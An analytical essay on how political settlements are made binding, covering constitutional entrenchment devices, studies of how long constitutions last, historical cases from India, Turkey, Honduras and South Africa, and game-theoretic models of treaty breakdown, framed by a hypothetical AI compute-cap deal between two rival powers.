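# Machine-Enforced Commitments and the Entrenchment of Political Settlements

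## What does it mean for a settlement to be binding?

A *settlement* is an arrangement of power, rights or resources that the parties accept after a period of upheaval, such as a war, the formation of a new state or a sharp shift in power from one group to another. Peace treaties and founding constitutions are familiar examples. The parties usually try to make a settlement last, traditionally with legal and political tools such as supermajority rules for amendments, clauses that nobody may lawfully amend, and treaties between states. Researchers who study advanced AI have recently proposed another tool, AI systems that would monitor the terms and punish breaches without needing any person's cooperation. Whether such systems would make a settlement binding, and whether that would be good, depends partly on what "binding" means, and the word has several meanings.

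### Two rivals and a deal

Suppose that after a turbulent decade of very fast AI progress, two great powers, A and B, each fear that the other will soon gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one party to dominate all the others. They agree to split future resources equally, and each agrees to cap the computing power it devotes to AI so that neither can pull away from the other.

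The first half of this deal follows a model in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the model, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, and both sides put their chances at 50%. The model assumes that each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Racing is then worth ½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split gives each side 5,000.

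The result depends heavily on the assumption about risk. A power that valued every unit equally would expect 5,000.5 units from the race and would have no reason to sign. The result also depends on uncertainty about who would win. With logarithmic utility, both sides prefer an even split to the race only while each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, some deal is still better for both than racing, but the favourite will hold out for a larger share. And if A signs and later discovers that it could have won, it can take the 5,000 units it promised to B. This is a *commitment problem*, in which the parties prefer a deal to conflict but cannot trust each other to keep it once power shifts.

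The cap on computing power resembles a real proposal. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in AI training runs and tracking AI chips to verify compliance. They think the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to talk about advanced AI, with a meeting due by November.

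### Critical junctures

Political scientists call periods like the one in which A and B negotiate *critical junctures*. In these periods, people can make choices that are usually closed to them, and the results tend to persist. Definitions vary, but according to Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, they share a focus on events in the distant past, generally concentrated in a short period, that have a crucial effect on outcomes much later. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define the term more strictly, as a relatively short period in which the choices of the people involved are substantially more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. "Short" is relative to the length of time that follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for an outcome one year later.

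Capoccia and Kelemen add two qualifications. A juncture is critical for a particular institution, so the years of the AI race may decide the balance of power between A and B and leave each country's party system untouched. A juncture also does not have to produce change. If A and B come close to a deal and then fall back to where they started, the episode is still a critical juncture, because a different result was possible. Researchers who look only at cases that ended in change will draw flawed conclusions about what caused it. Likewise, anyone who studies only the settlements that lasted will probably overrate the devices their founders used to protect them.

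In Forethought's model, the range of terms that A and B can agree on narrows as they learn more about who is ahead. They therefore have a reason to sign early, when they know least about what they are signing.

### Entrenchment and lock-in

Once A and B have agreed on terms, they will want to protect them. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change by lawful means. The extreme case is an *eternity clause*, a constitutional provision that declares another provision unamendable. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment more broadly, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be, and distinguishes two forms. Formal entrenchment works through legal rules about procedure, such as a required supermajority. Functional entrenchment works by changing the politics around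 a rule, so that its defenders grow stronger or its opponents weaker. For example, Social Security, the American public pension programme created under Franklin Roosevelt, has no special legal protection against repeal, but it survives because it gave a large number of people a reason to defend it.

A and B could entrench the treaty formally, by each writing it into its constitution, and functionally, by building a shared chip industry so that factories and jobs in both countries would suffer if either one left the deal. Levinson and Sachs point out that once functional methods count, it becomes hard to separate entrenchment from ordinary politics, since almost every successful policy creates some supporters. This is a good reason to keep the word for the formal kind, even though political support can sustain a rule that has no legal protection, and losing that support can bring down a rule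 that has strong legal protection.

*Lock-in* is a claim about the long-run future rather than about legal procedure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and if afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance. Human extinction would count as lock-in, even though no one would need to enforce it.

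Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This definition depends on what someone is able to do. Finnveden and colleagues object that it therefore requires deciding whose options count, which is awkward when the relevant actors include AI systems that people built to dislike certain changes. Suppose that A and B keep a joint power to rewrite their treaty, and that everyone who will ever hold that power has firm reasons never to use it. This is clearly lock-in on the probabilistic definition if the outcome was open before they signed, but it is unclear whether it counts as lock-in on Ord's definition, because the change remains possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) prefers the probabilistic definition because some of the most important cases are those in which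 the people in power could change course but won't.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilistic definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze the first available idea from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to new arguments. Both count as lock-in if the future has become predictable, though most people would judge them very differently.

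### Binding a rival and binding a successor

Discussions of binding often confuse two problems that A and B face at the same time. A wants to bind B now, and A's present government also wants to bind its successors, some of which may think the deal was a mistake.

It is hard for two rivals, A and B, to bind each other because no stronger authority stands above them both. But they are at least separate parties with their own interests. B can watch A, and if A cheats, B can complain and retaliate and has a strong reason to do so.

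Binding a successor is harder in one respect, because the successor inherits the powers of the government that made the promise. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, traces this worry back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him, so someone bound only to himself is not bound. Lawyers usually answer that courts hold governments to their constitutions. Levinson thinks this leaves unexplained why officials who control the money and the army should obey judges who control neither. Presidents and popular majorities have at times broken constitutional rules in an emergency, or rewritten them, and Levinson is puzzled that they do not do so every time the rules get in their way.

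A treaty can help A's government bind its successors, because it gives B a standing interest in holding them to the terms. This help lasts only as long as B's interest does. If in fifty years both governments have come to see the cap as a mistake, neither will want to enforce it, and an ordinary treaty will lapse by agreement. A machine that kept enforcing the cap would bind both sets of successors against their wishes, which no treaty between states can do on its own.

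It is also easier to defend A and B binding each other than binding their successors, because A and B both expect to gain, while their successors take no part in the negotiation. Levinson and Sachs describe a widely held democratic principle that governments may not bind future governments. They find it odd that lawyers apply this principle to statutes while celebrating constitutions, which do much the same thing. Lawyers dispute the principle even for ordinary legislation. Posner and Vermeule have defended a legislature's right to pass laws that later legislatures can repeal only by special procedures. Sterk (2003) replied that their case is incoherent because they never settle whether courts should enforce such laws. His objection applies well beyond legislatures, since declaring a rule permanent does not settle who will act when someone breaks it.

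### What a binding rule needs

For the cap to bind A, four conditions have to hold.

For a settlement to be binding, someone or something has to detect breaches. If A builds an undeclared data centre inside a mountain, B needs a way to find out. Someone then has to judge whether the data centre is a breach, because A may reply that the machines forecast the weather and that the treaty does not cover them. A breach also has to have a consequence that outweighs what A gains by cheating. This is hard to achieve when the gain is very large. Forethought notes that sanctions and a damaged reputation mean little to a power that can win a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. Finally, A must not be able to change the rule on its own, for instance by having its own legislature vote to double the cap.

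An *enforcer* is whatever detects a breach, judges it and applies the consequence. It may be a court, a state, a chip or an AI system, and different enforcers may share these tasks.

A recent understanding between the United States and China shows how much a settlement can lack. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which operations count as "major", so outsiders could not judge whether either side had complied even if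 they could observe every operation. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands.

### Five ways out

A party that finds a rule inconvenient does not have to defy it openly. It can escape by any of five routes, which the deal between A and B illustrates:

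- **Amendment.** A and B follow the treaty's own procedure and raise the cap.
- **Reinterpretation.** A's lawyers conclude that "computing power" covers the training of new AI models but not the running of finished ones.
- **Non-enforcement.** B learns that A has exceeded the cap and does nothing, because it needs A's trade.
- **Exit.** A gives notice and withdraws from the treaty.
- **Replacement of the whole order.** A revolution topples A's government, and the new rulers declare that the old state's promises died with it.

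Undetected cheating counts as non-enforcement, since in both cases the text stands and a breach has no consequence. Amendment is the only route that a settlement may openly invite. The *revision rule*, which sets out who may change a settlement and how, can make amendment easy, hard or impossible. Making it impossible leaves the other four routes open and may make governments more likely to use them, because a government that cannot lawfully adjust a bad rule has more reason to reinterpret it, ignore it or abandon the settlement.

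The following sections assess each device, from supermajority rules to AI-run institutions, by which of these five routes it closes.

### Checking a promise and enforcing it

Proposals to use AI in settlements differ in how much the machine would do. An *AI-verifiable commitment* is a promise that an AI system can monitor, reporting whether it has been kept. A and B might give such a system access to chip records and electricity data from every large data centre, and it would tell both governments whether each had stayed under the cap. People would still decide how to respond to a breach, so they could choose not to enforce the commitment.

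A *machine-enforced commitment* is a promise whose breach a technical system blocks or punishes without a new human decision. Here, the chips might stop working once A passed the limit. Some proposals go much further. Forethought considers a military that both powers would build together and place under AI systems bound to enforce the deal. If that force could launch a major operation with no human involved, it would conflict directly with the understanding Bessent described.

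Some arrangements fall in between, such as an AI arbitrator that rules on disputes while human officials carry out its rulings. The fourth condition needs separate attention in all of them. A chip that shuts down above a fixed limit does not bind A if A's engineers can reset the limit.

Much of the writing on machine enforcement assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI able to match or beat any given person at every task, at no greater cost. Enforcement now depends on inspectors, judges and soldiers, who can refuse, tire, take bribes or change their minds. AGI could in principle do all their work, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years.

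That argument depends on *alignment*, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers intended. If A and B built a joint enforcer that pursued goals slightly different from those in their treaty, it could hold them to terms that neither had accepted. Finnveden and colleagues write that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. They suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution, but they do not claim that anyone will find it before such systems are in use.

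## How do constitutions make rules hard to change, and how well does it work?

Machine enforcers are still mostly proposals, but founders have tried to bind their successors with written constitutions for more than two centuries. They have relied on a few devices, and political scientists have measured how long these constitutions last.

### Supermajorities and ratification by states

The simplest way to make a rule hard to change is to require more votes to change it than to pass an ordinary law. Article V of the United States Constitution requires two-thirds of both chambers of Congress to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, to ratify it. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never reached that number. Members of Congress have introduced more than 10,000 proposals since 1789.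 Congress sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27.

Any thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. James Madison, one of the drafters, defended Article V as a middle course between a constitution that changes too easily and one so rigid that it would "perpetuate its discovered faults".

Article V's procedure is more open to dispute than its voting thresholds make it seem. For example, it sets no deadline for ratification. Congress proposed the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789, and the states completed its ratification in 1992. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in American history, and that whether an attempted amendment succeeds does not depend mainly on whether it followed the written rules. If that is right,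 even in the United States, known for its rigid constitution, an amendment is valid partly because officials agree to treat it as valid.

Article V also protects a few provisions from amendment. Until 1808, nobody could amend the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves, or a clause about direct taxes. This limit was an early *sunset clause*, a term that ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. Article V also says, with no end date, that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Both protections covered bargains that the delegates of 1787 had needed to reach agreement.

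### Referendums

Other constitutions require voters to approve amendments. Under section 128 of the Australian Constitution, an amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. By the end of 2023, Australian governments had put 45 proposals to voters, and eight had passed.

A constitution can also require a referendum for changes that incumbents are likely to want. In Sri Lanka, extending the term of the president or of parliament beyond six years takes a two-thirds vote in parliament and a referendum, while shortening either term needs no referendum. But how well a referendum protects a rule depends on the voters and the people who run the vote. Article 226 of the Egyptian Constitution bars amendments to the rules on re-electing the president unless they add guarantees. In 2019 the government proposed lengthening President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's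 term from four years to six and letting him run for a third term. Voters approved the package in a referendum, although the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, a research group, suggested that it violated Article 226.

### Protecting the amendment rule itself

A simple majority can repeal a supermajority rule that does not cover itself. Section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act requires the votes of three-quarters of all members of parliament, or a majority in a referendum, to change the voting age or the maximum term of parliament. But section 268 is not on its own list of protected provisions, so a government with a bare majority could repeal it and then change the voting age.

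*Double entrenchment* closes this gap by applying the special procedure to the amendment rule as well. Section 41 of the Canadian Constitution requires the consent of every province to change certain matters, including the monarchy and section 41 itself. In the United States, scholars disagree about whether one amendment could delete the protection for states' equal Senate votes and a later one reduce a state's votes. *America's Amoral Constitution*, a law review article, argues that every rule in the US Constitution can be amended.

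Double entrenchment assumes that an amendment rule can govern its own amendment. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, denied this in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law" (1969). His example was section 88 of the Danish Constitution. Under section 88, parliament must pass an amendment, a newly elected parliament must pass it again unchanged, and then voters must approve it by a majority that includes at least 40% of the electorate. Suppose the Danes use this procedure to replace section 88 with an easier rule, under which a two-thirds vote in parliament is enough. The argument that the new rule is valid runs as follows:

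1. The constitution can be amended only by the section 88 procedure.
2. The Danes used that procedure to adopt a rule that the constitution can be amended only by a two-thirds vote in parliament.
3. Therefore the constitution can be amended only by a two-thirds vote in parliament.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, and Ross held that no valid argument can do that. He still thought Denmark could replace section 88. He proposed that an unwritten higher norm requires people to obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. People who replace section 88 are applying this norm, and section 88 gives them no power to change the norm itself.

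The usual reply, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed, is that the two rules apply at different times. Section 88 governs amendments until the Danes replace it, and the new rule governs them afterwards, so the two never conflict. This seems right, but it reads the words "until replaced" into section 88, which brings it close to Ross's unwritten norm. Britain, Turkey and Taiwan have all changed their amendment rules in recent decades, even though logicians have not settled the question.

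If an amendment rule can be used to amend itself, double entrenchment is weaker than it looks. A two-thirds majority that exists for a single day can lower the threshold to a simple majority, and every later majority can then change the rules that the threshold protected.

### Eternity clauses

Founders who do not trust any majority with a subject can forbid amendments on it. Most amendments to Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, need two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

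The drafters had seen a supermajority rule fail. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote met the Weimar constitution's two-thirds requirement, but the police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies and driven others into hiding.

Even Article 79(3) leaves some room for change. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret wiretapping without court review. Three of its eight judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated the protected principles. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers dispute whether the protected principles would bind the drafters of the new constitution.

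Unamendable provisions have become more common in constitutions. Yaniv Roznai, a legal scholar, surveyed constitutions since 1789 and found such provisions in 17% of those enacted before 1945, 27% of those enacted from 1945 to 1988, and more than half of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. Leviton's *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, discusses an earlier attempt at permanence, the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina of 1669, which Albert attributes to John Locke. The document was meant to last for all time, but the colony's own proprietors soon began rewriting it.

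### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on how long constitutions last comes from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), who recorded every constitution they could identify in every independent state from 1789 to 2006 for *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. They counted a constitution as ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it. Of the 792 constitutional systems they found, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They used survival analysis to avoid treating the constitutions still in force as though they had ended in 2006. Epidemiologists use the same method to study mortality when some patients are still alive.

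They estimated that constitutions last 17 years on average. Half last no longer than 18 years, and only 19% reach 50. The average ranges from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the median lifespan is 19 years. They point out in the conclusion that Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions should expire after exactly that period.

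One of the book's figures is hard to reconcile with this. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a passage in which the risk that a constitution ends peaks at age fifteen, at roughly 27 per 1,000, and then falls. If the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, at least 59% of constitutions would still be in force at nineteen. The general pattern, in which constitutions become safer after surviving their first few decades, is more trustworthy than any single rate.

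Constitutions also last longer in established democracies. Albert told Leviton that the average in democracies is 43 years. Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at Liverpool, found the same average for 95 constitutions from Western Europe and North America.

All these numbers measure how long a document survives, not how long a settlement does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that replacements moderately resemble their predecessors (a correlation of 0.53). In Chile, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's military government introduced in 1980 outlived the dictatorship, although later governments amended it heavily. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of the census while its government remained authoritarian, so the settlement, in the sense of who held power, lasted far longer than any of the documents.

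Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. They estimated how likely each constitution's procedures made an amendment, holding other conditions at their average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. They explain that when a leader wants to break a constitutional limit but can't change it lawfully, replacing the whole constitution becomes more attractive.

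Tsebelis (2021) cautions in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that the estimate of flexibility draws on how often countries actually amended their constitutions, and that the sample includes authoritarian regimes, where the text may not constrain anyone. His list of democratic constitutions more than a century old contains three rigid ones, those of the United States, Canada and Austria, and six flexible ones, including those of Norway and Belgium. He acknowledges that a list of survivors cannot show which constitutions are likely to last. The evidence as a whole suggests that making a constitution very hard to amend does not reliably prolong its life and may shorten it.

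### Does a harder rule mean fewer amendments?

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) tested whether demanding procedures reduce the number of amendments. Across 790 constitutions, they found that none of their measures of formal difficulty had a statistically significant effect. Higher voting thresholds were associated with more frequent amendments. The best predictor was what they call amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

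That measure can be misleading when the amendment rule is strict. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, another law review article, notes that it would make American amendment culture look extremely resistant to change, because the country never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state legislature to agree to any change, and states did block proposed amendments, so the lack of amendments reflects the rule at least as much as the culture.

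Tsebelis also objects to the statistics. Studies that use the past rate of amendment to predict the present rate tend to exaggerate the effect of the past and hide the effect of the rules. He instead built an index of rigidity from the full amendment procedures of 94 democracies and asked experts to rate the importance of each amendment. He argues that rigid rules should make significant amendments rare, but flexible rules only make them possible, and politicians may not want any. Countries with flexible rules should therefore vary widely in how often they pass significant amendments, and a model that fits one straight line through all the data will miss this. Tsebelis used a model that allows for this variation and found that rigidity does reduce amendments, most clearly the important ones.

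Researchers still disagree about whether a constitution's rigidity affects how often it is amended, partly because they define rigidity differently. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found an effect and four that found none. Tsebelis's *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* extends his rigidity index to 103 democracies. The index correlates at 0.78 with one rival measure but at only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's. His result is plausible for democracies, but it is hard to predict from a constitution's text alone how often people will change it.

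### Judges who refuse an amendment

When a majority passes an amendment that the constitution forbids, a court has to decide whether to strike it down. India's Supreme Court limited Parliament's amending power even though the constitution had no eternity clause. Parliament had amended the constitution in 1971 to confirm that it could change any provision, including fundamental rights. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure".

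Within days, the government appointed a judge from the minority as Chief Justice, passing over three more senior judges from the majority, all of whom resigned. In 1976, during the state of emergency under Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, Parliament adopted an amendment that barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. The court struck that down too, in *Minerva Mills* (1980). The doctrine survived because judges kept applying it and later governments put up with the results.

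Article 4 of the Turkish Constitution forbids amending the first three articles or even proposing to amend them, and Article 2 describes the republic as secular. In February 2008, 411 of the 550 members of parliament voted to amend two other articles so that women could wear headscarves at university. The constitution allowed the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for defects of form, such as a missing majority. In June the court annulled the amendments by nine votes to two. It reasoned that an amendment undermining the secular character of the state could not be properly proposed, and that an improper proposal is a defect of form.

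Critics thought the court was enlarging its own powers. The ruling also did not preserve the headscarf ban for long. From 2010, Turkey's Higher Education Council told universities to stop removing students who wore headscarves, and the ban faded without any change to the text the court had defended.

### A court that removes an eternity clause

The Honduran Constitution of 1982 contained one of the world's strictest bans on presidential re-election. Article 239 barred anyone who had served as president from doing so again. Officials who proposed changing this would immediately lose their office and be excluded from public posts for ten years. Article 374 made both the ban and itself unamendable.

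In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of seeking re-election, and soldiers flew him out of the country. Six years later, a group of legislators and a former president asked the Supreme Court to set aside the ban on re-election. In April 2015 the court's constitutional chamber declared Article 239 inapplicable, on the ground that it violated rights to political participation and free expression protected by the constitution and the American Convention on Human Rights. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and won.

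The judges responsible for enforcing the clause set it aside without an amendment by deciding that it did not apply, and no higher national court could overrule them. The chamber's membership mattered a great deal. In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, then led by Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges.

### The Cape franchise

South African politicians got round a doubly entrenched rule while following its wording. The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute, joined four colonies into one country. In the Cape, men who met property and literacy tests could vote regardless of race, while the other provinces excluded nearly everyone who was not white. As part of the bargain, section 35 said that no law could take away a Cape voter's rights because of race unless two-thirds of the total membership of both chambers of parliament, sitting together, agreed. Section 152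 required the same procedure to change section 35 or section 152 itself.

The rule gave no protection when the required majority existed. In 1936 a joint sitting voted by a large margin to remove Black voters in the Cape from the common electoral roll. The National Party won power in 1948 and set out to do the same to Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed ancestry) voters, but it lacked the required two-thirds majority.

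The government first tried to ignore the procedure. In 1951 the two chambers sat separately and passed, by simple majorities, a law that moved Coloured voters to a separate roll. The government argued that Britain had made South Africa's parliament fully sovereign in 1931, so the old procedure no longer bound it. In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (March 1952), the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously declared the law invalid. It reasoned that a parliament can be sovereign and still have to follow a set procedure to make law, and that for this subject "Parliament" meant the two chambers sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority.

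The government then had Parliament pass another law by simple majority, which made Parliament's own members a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the Appellate Division. This body reversed the *Harris* decision. In November 1952 the Appellate Division struck down that law too, ruling that the new court was simply Parliament under another name. Joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 failed to produce the required two-thirds majority.

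In 1955 the government changed the membership of the court and the Senate. One law required eleven judges to sit in cases about the validity of Acts of Parliament, and the government appointed five new judges. Another enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how senators were chosen, so that the National Party held 77 seats. Section 152 did not protect the composition of the Senate, and both laws needed only a simple majority in each chamber.

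The effect is easy to calculate. The House of Assembly had 159 members, and the National Party had won 94 seats in 1953.

| | Before 1955 | After the Senate Act |
|---|---|---|
| House of Assembly | 159 | 159 |
| Senate | 48 | 89 |
| Both chambers | 207 | 248 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 138 | 166 |
| Senators needed in addition to the 94 | 44 of 48 | 72 of 89 |

With 77 senators, the party had 171 votes, five more than it needed. A joint sitting in 1956 put Coloured voters on the separate roll and barred courts from questioning almost any Act of Parliament. In *Collins v Minister of the Interior*, reported in 1957, ten of the eleven judges upheld the whole scheme. They reasoned that Parliament could change the Senate by ordinary law and that its motive was irrelevant. Oliver Schreiner dissented, arguing that a Senate created to evade section 152 was not a genuine chamber of Parliament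 within the meaning of that section.

The South African founders entrenched the threshold and the amendment rule but not the membership of the voting body. If A and B required a two-thirds vote of a joint council to raise their cap on computing power, they would also have to entrench the council's membership and method of appointment.

### Which ways out stay open

All of these devices restrict amendment, which is one of the five ways out. Supermajority and referendum requirements make amendment harder, and double entrenchment stops a bare majority from repealing those requirements first. An eternity clause prohibits any amendment on the subjects it lists. Whether founders are entitled to bind later generations in this way is a separate question.

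None of the devices prevents reinterpretation. Judges may tighten a rule, as in India, or nullify it, as in Honduras. A rule can also go unenforced, as the end of the Turkish headscarf ban illustrates. Exit is a smaller concern for constitutions than for treaties, because a region can usually leave only by seceding.

The whole constitution can also be replaced. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to approve any amendment, but the drafters of 1787 ignored this and provided that their new constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil declared void a constitution that would have prevented his re-election and issued another. *How Constitutions Die* (Albert 2025) contrasts such sudden collapses with countries whose political elites lawfully start again, and with the United States, where nobody seriously considers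 doing so.

Elkins and colleagues offer an answer to Levinson's puzzle about why governments obey constitutions at all. Constitutions lack the outside guarantor that commercial contracts have, usually a court backed by the state. But a written text can give citizens and officials a common definition of a violation, so that each of them can expect others to join in resisting one. A leader who anticipates this resistance may not attempt a violation. The mechanism depends on enough people recognising the breach, caring about it and being able to punish it.

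Entrenchment partly worked in South Africa. The government obeyed the rulings of 1952 and spent years looking for a method that the judges would accept, which suggests that open defiance would have damaged it. But the people whose voting rights were at stake were a small part of the electorate, and most of the voters who could have removed the government were white.

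## Why do treaties between rivals break down?

The South African government of the 1950s had to work around judges whose rulings it was reluctant to defy, but states that sign a treaty with a rival usually face no such court. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. A and B, the two powers that want to split future resources equally and cap their computing power, would therefore rely mainly on each other's continuing interest in the deal.

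### Why a better deal can still fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is almost always some division that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why states sometimes fail to agree on one. The first is that states hide their real strength and resolve. The second is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side hides anything.

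In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 unit in every period. A's chance of winning a war is *p₁* now, and it will rise to *p₂* in the next period and stay there. War costs B an amount *c*. Both states value a payoff that arrives one period later at a fraction δ of its worth today. This fraction is the *discount factor*, and a low δ means that a state cares little about the future. B does best to attack immediately if

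δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80%, and that a war costs each side 1 unit. All the benefits, present and future, are then worth 10 units. If the two fight now, each expects 5 units minus the cost of war, or 4. If they split the benefits equally for ever, each gets 5, so both prefer the split. But once A's chance reaches 80%, B would expect only 1 unit from a war, so A can demand nine-tenths of the benefits and B will give in. B can foresee this, and even if A handed over the whole benefit in the first period, B would end up with only 1.9 units. B therefore prefers to fight at once, which gives it an expected 4.

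In this example, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears that A will attack first. Fearon's historical illustration is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to break the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

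Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides gain by not fighting. In one version of his model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and very patient states will fight if the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A large shift is most dangerous when it is fast, because a slow one gives the two sides time to adjust their terms.

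An AI race could produce a change of this kind. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

Fearon mentions that a rising state can remedy this by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. In the deal between A and B, the equal split requires A to hand over half of everything when it is strongest and B is least able to respond if A refuses. The cap on computing power is meant to prevent that situation by limiting A's strength in this way, so it is the more credible part of the deal, provided that each side can tell whether the other is keeping to the cap.

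### When repetition keeps a promise

Rivals that deal with each other again and again have another reason to keep their word, because cheating today can end cooperation tomorrow. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects (breaks the agreement). There are four possible payoffs in each round:

- *T*, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
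- *R*, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

*T* is the largest payoff, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer *R* to *P*.

Now suppose that the game goes on indefinitely and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates receives *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects receives *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating if

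δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to last. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. The discount factor can also include the chance that the relationship will end for some outside reason, so a government that expects to lose power soon may act as though its discount factor were low.

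This calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate in the next round. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of future punishment cannot protect either of them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead.

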